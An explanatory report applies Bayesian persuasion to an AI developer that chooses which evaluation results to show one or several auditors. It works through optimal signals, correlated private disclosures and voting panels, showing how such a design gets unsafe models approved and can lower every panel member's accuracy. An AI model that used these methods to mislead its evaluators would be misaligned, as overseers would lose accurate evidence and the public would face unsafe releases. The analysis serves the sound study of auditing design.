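# Multi-receiver Bayesian persuasion and selective disclosure of AI evaluation results to several auditors

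## What is Bayesian persuasion, and what does "worse off" mean for an auditor?

Bayesian persuasion is the economic theory of influence through evidence. A sender wants a receiver to take a particular action, but cannot pay, threaten or lie to the receiver. It can only choose what evidence the receiver will see, by deciding which tests to run, how hard to make them and how coarsely to report the results. The theory took its present form in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which asked whether a sender can gain this way even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows what the sender is doing. The sender often can. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) surveys later applications of the model to school grades, bank stress tests, medical research, police patrols and many other subjects.

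A company that builds an advanced AI model is in much the same position as the sender. It tests the model for dangerous abilities and other faults, and outside auditors form their views partly from the results it lets them see. Here, "auditor" means any outside evaluator, assessor or regulator that judges the model or the company's practices. There may be several auditors, and the company may show them different things. The question is whether it could choose those disclosures so that every auditor ends up worse off. Answering it requires the theory for a single auditor and a fixed baseline for judging whether an auditor is worse off.

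### One developer, one auditor

Suppose a developer has built a model that is either safe to release or unsafe. Economists call this unknown fact the state. Before any testing, the developer and the auditor both assign a probability of 0.3 to the model being safe, which is called the prior. The auditor approves or rejects the model, and its payoff is 1 for a right decision (approving a safe model or rejecting an unsafe one) and 0 for a wrong one. The developer's payoff is 1 if the auditor approves and 0 if it rejects, whatever the state. The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor trying to get a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3.

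Events run in a fixed order, which Kamenica sets out in six steps:

1. The developer chooses a signal.
2. The auditor observes which signal the developer chose.
3. Chance determines whether the model is safe.
4. Chance produces a message, with the probabilities that the signal lays down for that state.
5. The auditor sees the message.
6. The auditor approves or rejects.

In this list, a "signal" is the rule that generates the message, a table of how likely each message is in each state. For example, if every safe model and one in ten unsafe models pass an evaluation, that evaluation is a signal with the messages "pass" and "fail". The developer picks the signal before it knows how things will turn out and must then hand over whatever message results. Economists call this the commitment assumption. It is a strong assumption, although Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*,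 gives general conditions under which a sender who tests in private and discloses selectively does just as well as one who commits. Kamenica and Gentzkow regard drug trials as a close real-world fit, since a company has to submit a trial's design in advance and departing from it invalidates the study.

The theory applies even though no developer can discover the whole truth about a model. "Safe" can stand for "would pass the most thorough evaluation the developer is able to run". Choosing a signal then means choosing how precisely to reveal information the developer could obtain.

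Once the auditor has seen a message m, it revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(safe | m) = 0.3 × P(m | safe) / [0.3 × P(m | safe) + 0.7 × P(m | unsafe)]

The result is the auditor's posterior. Approving is right with probability equal to the posterior, and rejecting is right with one minus that probability, so the auditor approves when the posterior is at least one half. At exactly one half the two actions are equally good, and by the usual convention the auditor does what the sender prefers.

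### The developer's best signal

With no evidence, the auditor keeps its prior belief that the model has a 0.3 probability of being safe, and rejects it. The auditor is right 70% of the time, and the developer never gets an approval. With a perfectly revealing evaluation, the auditor would approve every safe model and reject every unsafe one, so the developer would have a 30% approval rate and the auditor would always be right.

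The developer can do better than 30%. It should always send "approve" when the model is safe, since each safe model behind that message both adds an approval and makes the message more believable. That leaves one number to choose: x, the probability of sending "approve" when the model is unsafe. The auditor will go along with the message only if

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 1/2, which means x ≤ 3/7.

The developer wants as many approvals as possible, so it sets x at 3/7. The auditor now approves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

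Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are safe, and all of them get "approve". Of the 700 unsafe ones, 300 get "approve" and 400 get "reject". The auditor therefore approves 600 models, half of them unsafe. It is right about 300 safe models and 400 unsafe ones, or 700 in all, the same number it would have got right by rejecting every model without reading anything.

The auditor has made no mistake. It knows that half of what it approves is unsafe and that the developer designed the evaluation to win approvals, but when it sees the "approve" message, rejecting would be no better than approving. Compared with having no evidence, it now lets through 300 unsafe models and 300 safe models that it would have stopped, and the two effects cancel. They cancel because the developer sends the "approve" message for as many unsafe models as it can without making the auditor prefer to reject. At that point, following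 the message adds nothing to the auditor's score. The "reject" message adds nothing either, because the auditor was going to reject anyway.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both features. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that this action is right, just as the auditor is certain that the 400 rejected models are all unsafe. When the receiver takes an action the sender likes better, the receiver is indifferent between that action and another, apart from some knife-edge cases.

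This result depends little on how the auditor breaks the tie at a posterior of one half. If the auditor approved only above one half, the developer could set x at 0.42, which would give a posterior of 0.505, an approval rate of 59.4% and an auditor who is right 70.6% of the time. The result also depends little on weighting both errors equally. An auditor that counts approving an unsafe model as three times as bad as rejecting a safe one will approve only at a posterior of at least 0.75. The developer then has to lower x to 1/7, and approvals fall to 40%. Per 1,000 models, the auditor makes 100 bad approvals at 3 points each, for a loss of 300 points. Rejecting every model would also lose 300 points, from 300 safe models at 1 point each, so the auditor again gains nothing from the evidence.

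### The general method

The best signal leaves the auditor with a posterior of 0.5 in 60% of cases and a posterior of 0 in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. By Bayes' rule, this holds for every signal, so evidence that raises the auditor's belief in some cases must lower it in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal. A sender can therefore choose such a distribution first and then work backwards to the signal. Here the probability of "approve" for an unsafe model is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

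This lets us find the best signal geometrically. The developer's payoff, plotted against the auditor's posterior, is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards. If a straight line joins two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior, its height at the prior is the developer's expected payoff from a signal that leads to those two posteriors. The highest payoff the developer can reach at each prior forms a curve called the concave closure, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the original graph. In the example, it equals 2μ, where μ is the probability of "safe", until μ reaches 0.5, and 1 from there on. At μ = 0.3 it is 0.6. A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the closure lies above the original graph at the prior. The sender does best to reveal nothing if the original graph is concave throughout, and everything if it is convex throughout. Kamenica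 traces the technique, which predates the theory of Bayesian persuasion, to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. They developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was worried about what American negotiating tactics might reveal about the American arsenal.

### Why a lone auditor cannot lose

The auditor's score of 0.70 is a floor. Whatever message arrives, the auditor could always take the action it would have taken with no evidence. If it does something else, that is because it expects to do at least as well. And since the posteriors average to the prior, always taking the old action would earn, on average, exactly what it earned before. Written out, with a₀ for the no-evidence action:

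average over messages of [best payoff at the posterior] ≥ average over messages of [payoff of a₀ at the posterior] = payoff of a₀ at the prior

Evidence that a self-interested party has selected can thus be useless to a single receiver, but on average it cannot be harmful.

The floor holds even if the auditor updates imperfectly. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) prove this for a receiver who moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, as people may do when they distrust algorithmic advice. In the example, an auditor that moves 80% of the way will approve only once the correct posterior reaches 0.55. A developer that knows this has to offer a more informative signal. Approvals drop to about 55%, and the auditor is right about 75% of the time, so it benefits from updating too little. If the developer wrongly assumes the auditor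 updates fully and keeps x at 3/7, it gets no approvals and the auditor is again right 70% of the time.

The proof does not cover auditors that overreact to evidence. An auditor that shifts its belief twice as far as it should would approve when the correct posterior is only 0.4. The developer could then win approval 75% of the time, and the auditor would be right only 55% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

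Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how far above the floor a receiver can rise in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. Their sender is an AI system and their receiver is its human user, but the mathematics is the same. The state is a string of n bits. The receiver guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess, while the sender scores a point for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1. With a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, this is the auditor's problem, and the receiver's expected score is 0.70 with or without the sender. The receiver also gains nothing from the sender when there are more bits, as long as they are statistically independent.

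The receiver can gain when the bits depend on one another, because a single message must cover all the bits and the sender may be unable to keep the receiver indifferent on each one. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit case in which the receiver expects 3.1 correct guesses from the prior alone and 3.9 under the sender's best signal, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The sender could have got up to 5.8 points if it could treat each bit separately, but it gets 5, and the 0.8 difference equals the receiver's gain.

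They also prove that the ratio can never exceed 1.5. When a bit's true value is 0, either the sender or the receiver can score a point on it, but not both, so the sender's gains come partly at the receiver's expense. The sender can always secure a fair amount by drawing a decoy string at random from the prior and reporting it with the real string, without revealing which is which. Wherever the two strings differ, the receiver faces even odds and can be willing to guess 1. The true maximum is between 1.26 and 1.5, but its exact value is an open question.

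### Several auditors

With more than one auditor, a signal gives, for each state, the probability of every combination of messages, one message per auditor. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, treat this general case with the same timing as before, in which the sender commits to the signal, chance determines the state, and the receivers get their messages and then act.

A signal is public if every auditor sees the same message, and private if each auditor gets a message that the others do not see. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, treat public signals as the special case of private ones in which the messages always match, so all receivers arrive at the same posterior. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) describes public signals as the realistic case when there are very many receivers or when they are likely to share what they hear.

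Private messages can be independent or correlated. They are independent if, given the state, each auditor's message is drawn separately, and correlated if the messages are drawn jointly, so that each auditor's message depends on the others'. The following example gives two auditors, A and B, the 3/7 signal from before and varies only the correlation between their messages when the model is unsafe.

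| Design | Each auditor approves | Each auditor is right | Both approve | At least one approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: A and B see the same message | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Private, independent | 60% | 70% | 43% | 77% |
| Private, correlated so that an unsafe model never gets both approvals | 60% | 70% | 30% | 90% |

Neither auditor could tell these designs apart from its own message and record, but the choice matters a great deal to the developer. If the developer needs both approvals, the public signal is the best of the three. If either approval is enough, it prefers the correlated design, in which B rejects every unsafe model that A approves. More generally, Bergemann and Morris state that public messages suit a designer who wants the receivers' actions to match perfectly, and private messages suit one who does not.

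The table assumes that each auditor cares only about whether its own verdict is right, so the argument for the 0.70 floor applies to A and B separately, however the developer correlates their messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the problem as much harder when messages are private and receivers also care about each other's actions (economists call this an externality). A receiver's action then depends on what it thinks the others have heard, as well as on its belief about the state. Their example is an auction, where a bidder may bid differently if it suspects that its rivals are well informed.

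### Worse off than what?

The auditor in the example is right 70% of the time. Whether the developer has made the auditor worse off depends on which alternative we compare this with.

| Point of comparison | Auditor's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No disclosure: the auditor sees nothing and rejects | 0.70 |
| Full disclosure: the auditor learns the state | 1.00 |
| The developer's best public signal | 0.70 |

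The auditor is 0.30 worse off than under full disclosure, and by that comparison almost any selective disclosure looks harmful. It is fair to complain that the developer withheld evidence it could have shown, but the complaint is about a missed gain and applies equally to a developer that stayed silent. Compared with no disclosure, the auditor has lost nothing. A critic who says selective disclosure hurts auditors and an economist who replies that a rational receiver cannot lose from information may both be describing the same 70%. Much of the disagreement on the subject comes from switching between these two comparisons.

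Comparison with the best public signal isolates the effect of moving from one shared report to separate private ones. In the example, the best public signal happens to give the same value as no disclosure, so the two benchmarks are easy to confuse. They differ in the six-bit case. Yachbes and Tardos note that their single receiver can equally stand for several receivers, one for each bit, who all read the same message. These could be six auditors, each judging a different property of a model from one public report. Together they expect 3.1 correct verdicts with no evidence and 3.9 under the developer's best public signal. In the signal that Yachbes and Tardos construct, three of the six auditors share the whole gain. If the developer can instead write to each auditor privately, it can treat the six properties as separate problems, leave every auditor no better off than with no evidence, and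 get the full 5.8 approvals it could not get with a public report. The auditors' expected total then falls back to 3.1, which is 0.8 lower than with the public report, though none of them does worse than with no evidence.

All these figures are expected values, calculated before any message arrives. An auditor that has just approved an unsafe model is worse off than if it had ignored the evidence, and under the developer's best signal that happens in 30% of cases. The expected payoff weighs those cases against the equally common ones in which the evidence led the auditor to approve a safe model it would otherwise have rejected. The payoffs are also the auditor's own. People injured by an unsafe model may weigh wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections differently, and a guaranteed minimum expected payoff for the auditor does not protect them.

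In its strict form, the question is whether a developer can choose what to show several auditors so that every one of them expects to do worse than if none had seen anything. In the example, the developer would have to push each auditor below 0.70.

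## When can a signal meant for one auditor harm the others?

If an auditor's payoff depends only on the state and its own verdict, no signal can leave it worse off than no disclosure would. This is true for any number of auditors, however the developer correlates their messages. If one auditor's verdict affects another's payoff, the guarantee fails, and a developer can leave every auditor worse off even with a single public report.

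### The guarantee without externalities

The argument for a lone auditor extends to any number. Let auditor i's payoff be uᵢ(a, θ), where a is its own verdict and θ is the state, and let P(m | θ) be the probability of the combination of messages m in state θ. If the auditor always gives its no-evidence verdict a₀, its expected payoff is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_m P(m | θ) uᵢ(a₀, θ) = Σ_θ P(θ) uᵢ(a₀, θ)

The two sides are equal because uᵢ(a₀, θ) does not depend on the message and the message probabilities add up to 1 in each state. The right-hand side is the payoff without disclosure, so an auditor that knows the signal can always do at least this well.

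This argument doesn't depend on the other auditors' verdicts. Auditor i keeps its floor even if the others misread their messages or collude with the developer. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* contains a closely related observation. If a signal makes it worthwhile for a receiver to follow its recommendation at all, then following is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whether or not the other receivers follow theirs.

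The auditor has to know how often safe and unsafe models get each message. If it believes that three in seven unsafe models get the "approve" message when in fact all of them do, it will approve every model and be right only 30% of the time.

### What the developer gains from correlation

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, studied a sender who writes privately to many receivers, each choosing whether to adopt a product, with no externalities between them. Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the form of the best policy when there are two states. In auditing terms, the developer recommends approval to everyone when the model is safe. When the model is unsafe, it can recommend approval to a given auditor with a probability no higher than that auditor's "persuasion level":

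[P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [gain from approving a safe model / loss from approving an unsafe one], or 1 if this is greater than 1

This gives a limit of 3/7 in the running example, and 1/7 for the stricter auditor that counts wrongful approvals three times as heavily. Each limit applies to one auditor, and within the limits the developer can freely choose which auditors receive "approve" together.

In Dughmi and Xu's linear program for the developer's task, each auditor's constraint contains only that auditor's own probability of receiving "approve" in each state. The probabilities of combinations of messages affect only the developer's payoff. The developer can therefore change the correlation between messages to raise its own payoff without changing any auditor's expected payoff.

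How the developer correlates its messages to the auditors depends on how much an extra approval is worth. Suppose auditor A has a persuasion level of 3/7 and the stricter auditor B has one of 1/7. A developer that needs both approvals wants the messages to coincide, so it sends "approve" to both auditors for 1/7 of unsafe models, to A alone for another 2/7, and to neither for the rest. As a result, 40% of all models get both approvals, which is the most that B's limit allows. This developer's payoff is supermodular, meaning that an approval is worth more when the developer already has others. Arieli and Babichenko prove that the best policy for any supermodular payoff correlates the favourable recommendations as much as possible.

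A developer that needs only one approval does better when the auditors approve different unsafe models. It sends "approve" to A alone for 3/7 of unsafe models and to B alone for a different 1/7, so 70% of all models get at least one approval. The developer's payoff is submodular, meaning that further approvals add less to it. In both designs, A approves 60% of models and B approves 40%, and neither auditor's expected payoff changes.

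With three auditors of the original kind, the developer can arrange for every unsafe model to get at least one approval, because their persuasion levels add up to 9/7, which is more than 1. Each auditor is still right 70% of the time, but all three no longer reject the same model. Dughmi and Xu give a starker example with n receivers and a prior of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 for nine auditors. The developer gets at least one approval 20% of the time with its best public signal and always with its best private signal. Each auditor is right 90% of the time under both signals.

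The developer can get much of this benefit without coordinating the messages. Dughmi and Xu prove that, with two states and a submodular payoff, independent messages achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the payoff from the best private signal. In the three-auditor case, 87% of models get at least one approval when the messages are independent. Separate evaluations with unrelated errors could therefore give the developer most of the gain, even if it never planned which auditor would see which result.

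### How one regulator's mistake can become another's loss

The next example was constructed for this report. A and B are regulators in different countries, each with the payoffs of the running example. B also loses 0.5 whenever A approves an unsafe model, perhaps because a model released in A's country soon reaches people in B's. The developer sends A the signal from the running example, which is "approve" for 3/7 of unsafe models, and sends B nothing.

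Out of 1,000 models, A approves 300 safe ones and 300 unsafe ones, and its expected payoff is still 0.70. B rejects every model and earns 700 points for the 700 it is right about, but it loses 0.5 points for each of the 300 unsafe models that A approves. B's total is 700 − 150 = 550 points, so its expected payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.55.

B cannot protect itself by ignoring evidence, since it has received none. The earlier proof fails because B's payoff now has the form u(B's verdict, A's verdict, θ). If B keeps its no-evidence verdict, it still faces the verdicts that A gives under the signal, whereas the no-disclosure payoff assumes that A rejects everything. The two payoffs that the proof treated as equal therefore differ.

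If the spillover runs both ways and the developer sends the same kind of signal to both regulators, each regulator is right about 700 models but loses 150 points from the other's mistakes, so both payoffs fall to 0.55. With a spillover of size s instead of 0.5, each regulator's payoff is 0.70 − 0.3s, which is below 0.70 for any positive s.

One objection is that a regulator that sees "approve" under this signal is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so it could reject at no cost to itself and spare the other regulator. The developer can remove the indifference, as before, by sending "approve" for 42% of unsafe models instead of 3/7. The payoffs become:

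| | B follows its messages | B ignores its messages |
|---|---|---|
| A follows its messages | A 0.559, B 0.559 | A 0.706, B 0.553 |
| A ignores its messages | A 0.553, B 0.706 | A 0.700, B 0.700 |

Each regulator gains 0.006 by following the messages it receives, whatever the other does, but doing so makes the other 0.147 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. The regulators reason correctly, and the evidence slightly improves each one's own verdicts.

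The regulators could avoid this loss by agreeing to reject together. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, study signals that receivers have no incentive to disobey, whether alone or together. In the example, suppose both regulators see the same message, after which the probability of "safe" is p. If both approve, each expects p − 0.5(1 − p). If both reject, each expects 1 − p. Approving together is at least as good only if p is 0.6 or more, so the developer can send "approve" for no more than 2/7 of unsafe models. At that limit, each regulator's payoff is back to 0.70 and approvals drop from 60% to 50%. But the agreement would need enforcement, because at any p between 0.5 and 0.6 each regulator would do better to break it and approve.

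Evidence that is just good enough to change the regulators' verdicts harms them, though better evidence would help them. If the developer sends both regulators "approve" for a fraction x of unsafe models, each expects a payoff of 1 − 1.05x. The signal harms them only when x is greater than 2/7, which puts this payoff below 0.70. With a fully revealing evaluation, x is 0 and both regulators get 1.00.

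### Which externalities do harm

The result depends on how A's verdicts affect B. In the example, B suffers when A approves an unsafe model but gets no benefit when A approves a safe one. If B also gained 0.5 from each safe model that A approved, the 300 good approvals would cancel the 300 bad ones and B's payoff would stay at 0.70. More generally, if A's effect on B is proportional to A's payoff, B cannot lose, because A's payoff never falls. B is harmed in the example because A counts one good approval as making up for one bad approval and B does not.

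The same signal would help B if the externality were different. Suppose B loses 0.5, the same amount as before, whenever A rejects a safe model, perhaps because B's hospitals then wait longer for a useful product. With no disclosure, A rejects all 300 safe models and B's payoff is 0.55. The developer's 3/7 signal leads A to approve them all, which raises B's payoff to 0.70.

Shaki and colleagues use an invented committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to show how such interests may differ within one body. They assume that if the committee approves an unsafe drug, a senior member loses 3 points after voting for it and 2 after voting against it, because the mistake damages the institution's reputation. A junior member also loses 3 points after voting for the drug but gains 2 after voting against it, for having given a warning that turned out to be right. The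 same mistaken approval therefore hurts a senior member who opposed the drug but helps a junior member who did.

### When it matters that the messages are private

In the two-way example, the developer does not need private messages. If A and B read one public report containing the 3/7 signal, they approve the same 300 unsafe models, each loses 150 points from the other's mistakes, and both end up at 0.55. They also end up at 0.55 if their messages are independent, or if the messages never lead both regulators to approve the same unsafe model. B's expected payoff is the sum of a term that depends on B's own verdicts and a term that depends on A's, so it makes no difference whether their mistakes fall on the same models.

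Correlation matters when a payoff depends on a combination of verdicts. Suppose A and B still care only about their own verdicts, and add a regulator C that receives no evidence. C scores 0.70 for its own verdicts, minus any loss caused by A and B. The table compares three versions of that loss under the three designs introduced earlier.

| C's loss on an unsafe model | Public signal | Private, independent | Private, never both approvals |
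|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each approval | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 if A and B both approve | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 if at least one approves | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

When the loss adds up across approvals, C's payoff is the same in every column. If an unsafe model does damage only after two approvals, private messages protect C by splitting the approvals between different models. If one approval is enough, the same splitting means that 600 unsafe models per thousand do damage instead of 300.

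Private messages can also matter without a joint payoff when the regulators have different standards, because they change how often each regulator approves as well as which approvals coincide. Suppose A approves at a posterior of 0.5, B approves only at 0.75, and the developer wants as many total approvals as possible. The developer's best public signal is designed to meet B's higher standard, and A, who sees the same report, approves only 100 unsafe models per thousand. With private messages, the developer can send A the weaker 3/7 signal, and A approves 300 unsafe models per thousand. Any regulator harmed by A's mistakes is then harmed three times as often.

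In the examples so far, the spillover never changed how a regulator wanted to respond to its own message, because the payoffs added up. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) gives a more general model, in which each receiver's payoff may depend on the whole set of receivers who take the sender's preferred action. Each receiver must then also consider what its message implies about the others' actions, as bidders do in an auction. The same is true on a voting panel, where one member's approval may count only if enough others approve.

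Shaki and colleagues point out that in such settings the sender can also coordinate the receivers' actions, even if it knows nothing about the state that they do not. For example, two drivers choosing between two equally good roads would benefit from following an app that sends them different ways, even though it gives them no information about the roads. Arieli and Babichenko extend their result on supermodular payoffs to receivers with externalities, but Shaki and colleagues show that finding the best signal is computationally intractable in general when arbitrarily large groups of receivers can deviate from it together.

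### Earlier work on harmful information

Long before they had a theory of persuasion, economists knew that information could hurt everyone who received it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considered traders who own claims to corn whose value depends on an uncertain event. In the paper's numerical example, identical traders each have 100 units now and will have 200 next year in state a, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 in state b. If one trader secretly learned the state in advance, they could sell the claims that were about to become worthless, and their expected utility would rise from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learned the state, prices would adjust at once, all the traders would keep what they had, and expected utility would remain at 9.54, so the information would have no value to them as a group.

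A public signal becomes harmful when the traders differ and dislike risk. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry year, while another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, they can agree beforehand to share the crop, and each is sure of 50 sacks. If a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who expects a harvest has no reason to share it, so before the announcement each faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had traded. The conclusion weakens if people can also use the news to make better investments, since that gain may offset the added risk.

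Full disclosure would help both regulators, who lose because the evidence is coarse, but it would not help the farmers. They lose because the forecast is accurate and public, and a vaguer forecast would harm them less.

In other games, full information hurts even people who do not mind risk. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game devised by Bassan and co-authors. A card is red or black with equal probability. One player guesses its colour aloud, then the other guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither player knows the colour, the second player names the other colour from the first, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

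Neither player can avoid this loss by ignoring the information. A second player who hears the right colour gets $2 for repeating it and nothing for contradicting it. Whoever pays the winnings saves $2 per round by telling both players the truth, and so would have a motive to harm every receiver with accurate, public evidence.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, modeled an outsider in this position as a "maven", who knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. They measure the maven's power by the "inducible set", which is all the outcomes the maven can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

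The word "only" makes this test demanding, because the maven cannot count on the players to choose the equilibrium it prefers. The 3/7 signal to the two regulators fails because each regulator is indifferent after "approve", so there is another equilibrium in which both reject everything and keep their 0.70. The 42% signal passes because following the messages is strictly best for each regulator, whatever the other does. A developer acting as a maven could therefore limit both regulators to 0.559 without relying on them to break ties in its favour.

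A receiver may also lose because others know it is informed. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs without seeing each other's choice, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other sees its output, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but the promise is not credible, because once the leader has made 6 units, the follower would earn 8 by making 4 instead of 9 by making 3.

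Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to how economists interpret such examples. They compare the equilibria of two separate games, one in which the player has the information and one in which it does not, and the other players know which game they are in. Neyman instead placed both situations inside one larger game, where a player cannot become worse off if its information improves while everyone else's stays the same. This is a good answer to the claim that knowledge itself hurts the person who has it, but it does not rule out harm to regulator B in the one-way example, where the developer informs only A. Consistent with Neyman's result, A does not lose, and B bears the whole loss even though its information has not changed.

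Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples of almost every possible pattern of gains and losses from information, including information that helps only the player who does not receive it and information that hurts both players. They single out zero-sum games as the exception. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no signal can make both players worse off.

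*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) identifies a broader class of games in which information is safe. In these games, given the players' information, one reachable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome, and that no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. The condition is also necessary in a limited sense. Whenever a range of possible payoffs forces a trade-off between players, there is a game with that range in which some player can do better with less information.

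The two regulators meet this condition under full disclosure. Both can get 1.00 at the same time, so neither can gain from a coarser report. Under the 42% signal they no longer meet it, because no outcome is best for both. A gets its highest payoff, 0.706, when it follows its messages and B ignores its own, but B then gets 0.553. In the only equilibrium, each gets 0.559, which is less than the 0.70 each would have had if the developer had shown them nothing.

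## Can private signals leave every member of an approval panel worse off?

A developer can use private signals to leave every member of a panel worse off, even when they all want the same decision. The two regulators in the earlier example decided separately, and each suffered from the other's mistakes. Panel members vote on a single decision, so each auditor's vote affects the others' payoffs. Suppose each auditor gets 1 if the panel's decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, whichever way that auditor voted. With no evidence and a prior of 0.3, they all vote to reject, and each expects a payoff of 0.70.

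Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, worked out how a sender should persuade such a panel. In their example, a government wants to ban cars on certain days of the year and needs two votes from a committee of three. The same figures apply to a developer that needs two approvals from three auditors, A, B and C. The auditors apply the same standard and do not tell one another what they have seen.

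### Three auditors, of whom two must approve

Assume for now that the auditors vote sincerely. Each votes to approve if its own posterior is at least one half, without considering how the others will vote or when its vote will matter.

The developer can give each auditor the 3/7 signal in three ways. In all of them, every auditor sees "approve" when the model is safe. The table gives the probability of each combination of messages when the model is unsafe.

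| Who sees "approve" | Public | Private, independent | Private, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3/7 | 27/343 | 0 |
| A and B only | 0 | 36/343 | 3/14 |
| A and C only | 0 | 36/343 | 3/14 |
| B and C only | 0 | 36/343 | 3/14 |
| One auditor only | 0 | 144/343 | 0 |
| Nobody | 4/7 | 64/343 | 5/14 |

In each column, any one auditor sees "approve" for 3/7 of unsafe models, so it follows the message.

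Kerman and colleagues describe a simple way to produce the correlated messages. In auditing terms, the developer runs one thorough evaluation, which always gives the right answer, and one lenient evaluation, which passes every safe model and 9/14 of unsafe ones. The developer shows the thorough result to one auditor chosen at random and the lenient result to the other two. No auditor knows which evaluation its result came from.

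The paper gives the approval rates but not the receivers' payoffs, which can be calculated from them. Under all three designs, the panel approves every safe model. Safe models make up 30% of the total, so any approvals above that share are mistakes, and the panel's chance of being right is 1.30 minus the approval rate.

| Design | Panel approves | Panel approves an unsafe model | Panel is right (each auditor's payoff) |
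|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Public | 60% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Private, independent | 58% | 28% | 0.72 |
| Private, correlated | 75% | 45% | 0.55 |

The correlated design lowers every auditor's payoff from 0.70 to 0.55. One of the three always has a perfectly accurate evaluation, but the other two can outvote that auditor.

The correlated signal gets more unsafe models approved because the developer spreads the auditors' mistakes across more models. Out of 1,000 models, each auditor votes to approve 300 unsafe ones, which makes 900 wrongful votes in all. Under the public signal, all three auditors vote for the same 300 unsafe models, although two votes would be enough to approve each one. The correlated signal leads exactly two auditors to vote for each of 450 unsafe models. As before, each auditor's own record is the same under either design.

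When the messages are independent, more of the wrongful votes have no effect on the outcome. About 294 unsafe models get a single vote, which is too few for approval, and another 55 get three, one more than needed. The panel therefore does slightly better than a lone auditor. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) describes the theorem as a result about voters with common preferences and diverse information, whose joint decision is better on average than any one voter's. The benefit depends on the approval rule as well as on independence. If a single approval were enough, the same independent messages would lead the panel to approve 81% of unsafe models, and the panel would be right only 43% of the time.

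### The general formula

The same count of wrongful votes gives a formula for any panel. Suppose k of the panel's n auditors must approve, and the prior probability p that the model is safe is below one half.

Each sincere auditor can be persuaded to vote for at most a share p/(1 − p) of unsafe models, which is a share p of all models. Together, n auditors can therefore cast at most pn wrongful votes per model on average. The panel needs k of these votes to approve an unsafe model, so it can wrongly approve at most a share pn/k of all models.

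Kerman and colleagues prove that the developer's best signal reaches this limit. The developer sends "approve" to everyone when the model is safe. When it is unsafe, the developer sends "approve" either to exactly k auditors, chosen at random, or to nobody. It follows that

panel's chance of being right = 1 − pn/k

Without evidence, the panel is right with probability 1 − p. Each auditor therefore loses p(n − k)/k, which is positive whenever k is less than n. With three auditors, two required approvals and a prior of 0.3, the loss is 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15, as in the table. Under a unanimity rule, k equals n, so the loss is zero and the developer can do no better with private signals than with a public one.

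The formula holds for p up to k/(n + k), which is 0.4 in the example. At that prior, the panel approves every unsafe model. For priors between k/(n + k) and one half, it still approves every model and is right with probability p, which is below 1 − p. Sincere auditors on a panel without a unanimity rule therefore lose at every prior below one half. If one approval out of three were enough, the limit would be 0.25. The running example's prior of 0.3 exceeds that limit, so the panel would approve every model and be right 30% of the time.

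Arieli and Babichenko had already found that the same signal is best for a sender whose receivers care only about their own actions. It harms none of those receivers, but it does harm receivers whose payoffs depend on the joint decision.

### The swing voter's curse

A sincere auditor votes as if its vote alone determined the panel's decision. A strategic auditor considers when its vote would be pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the decision, and what being pivotal would imply about the model.

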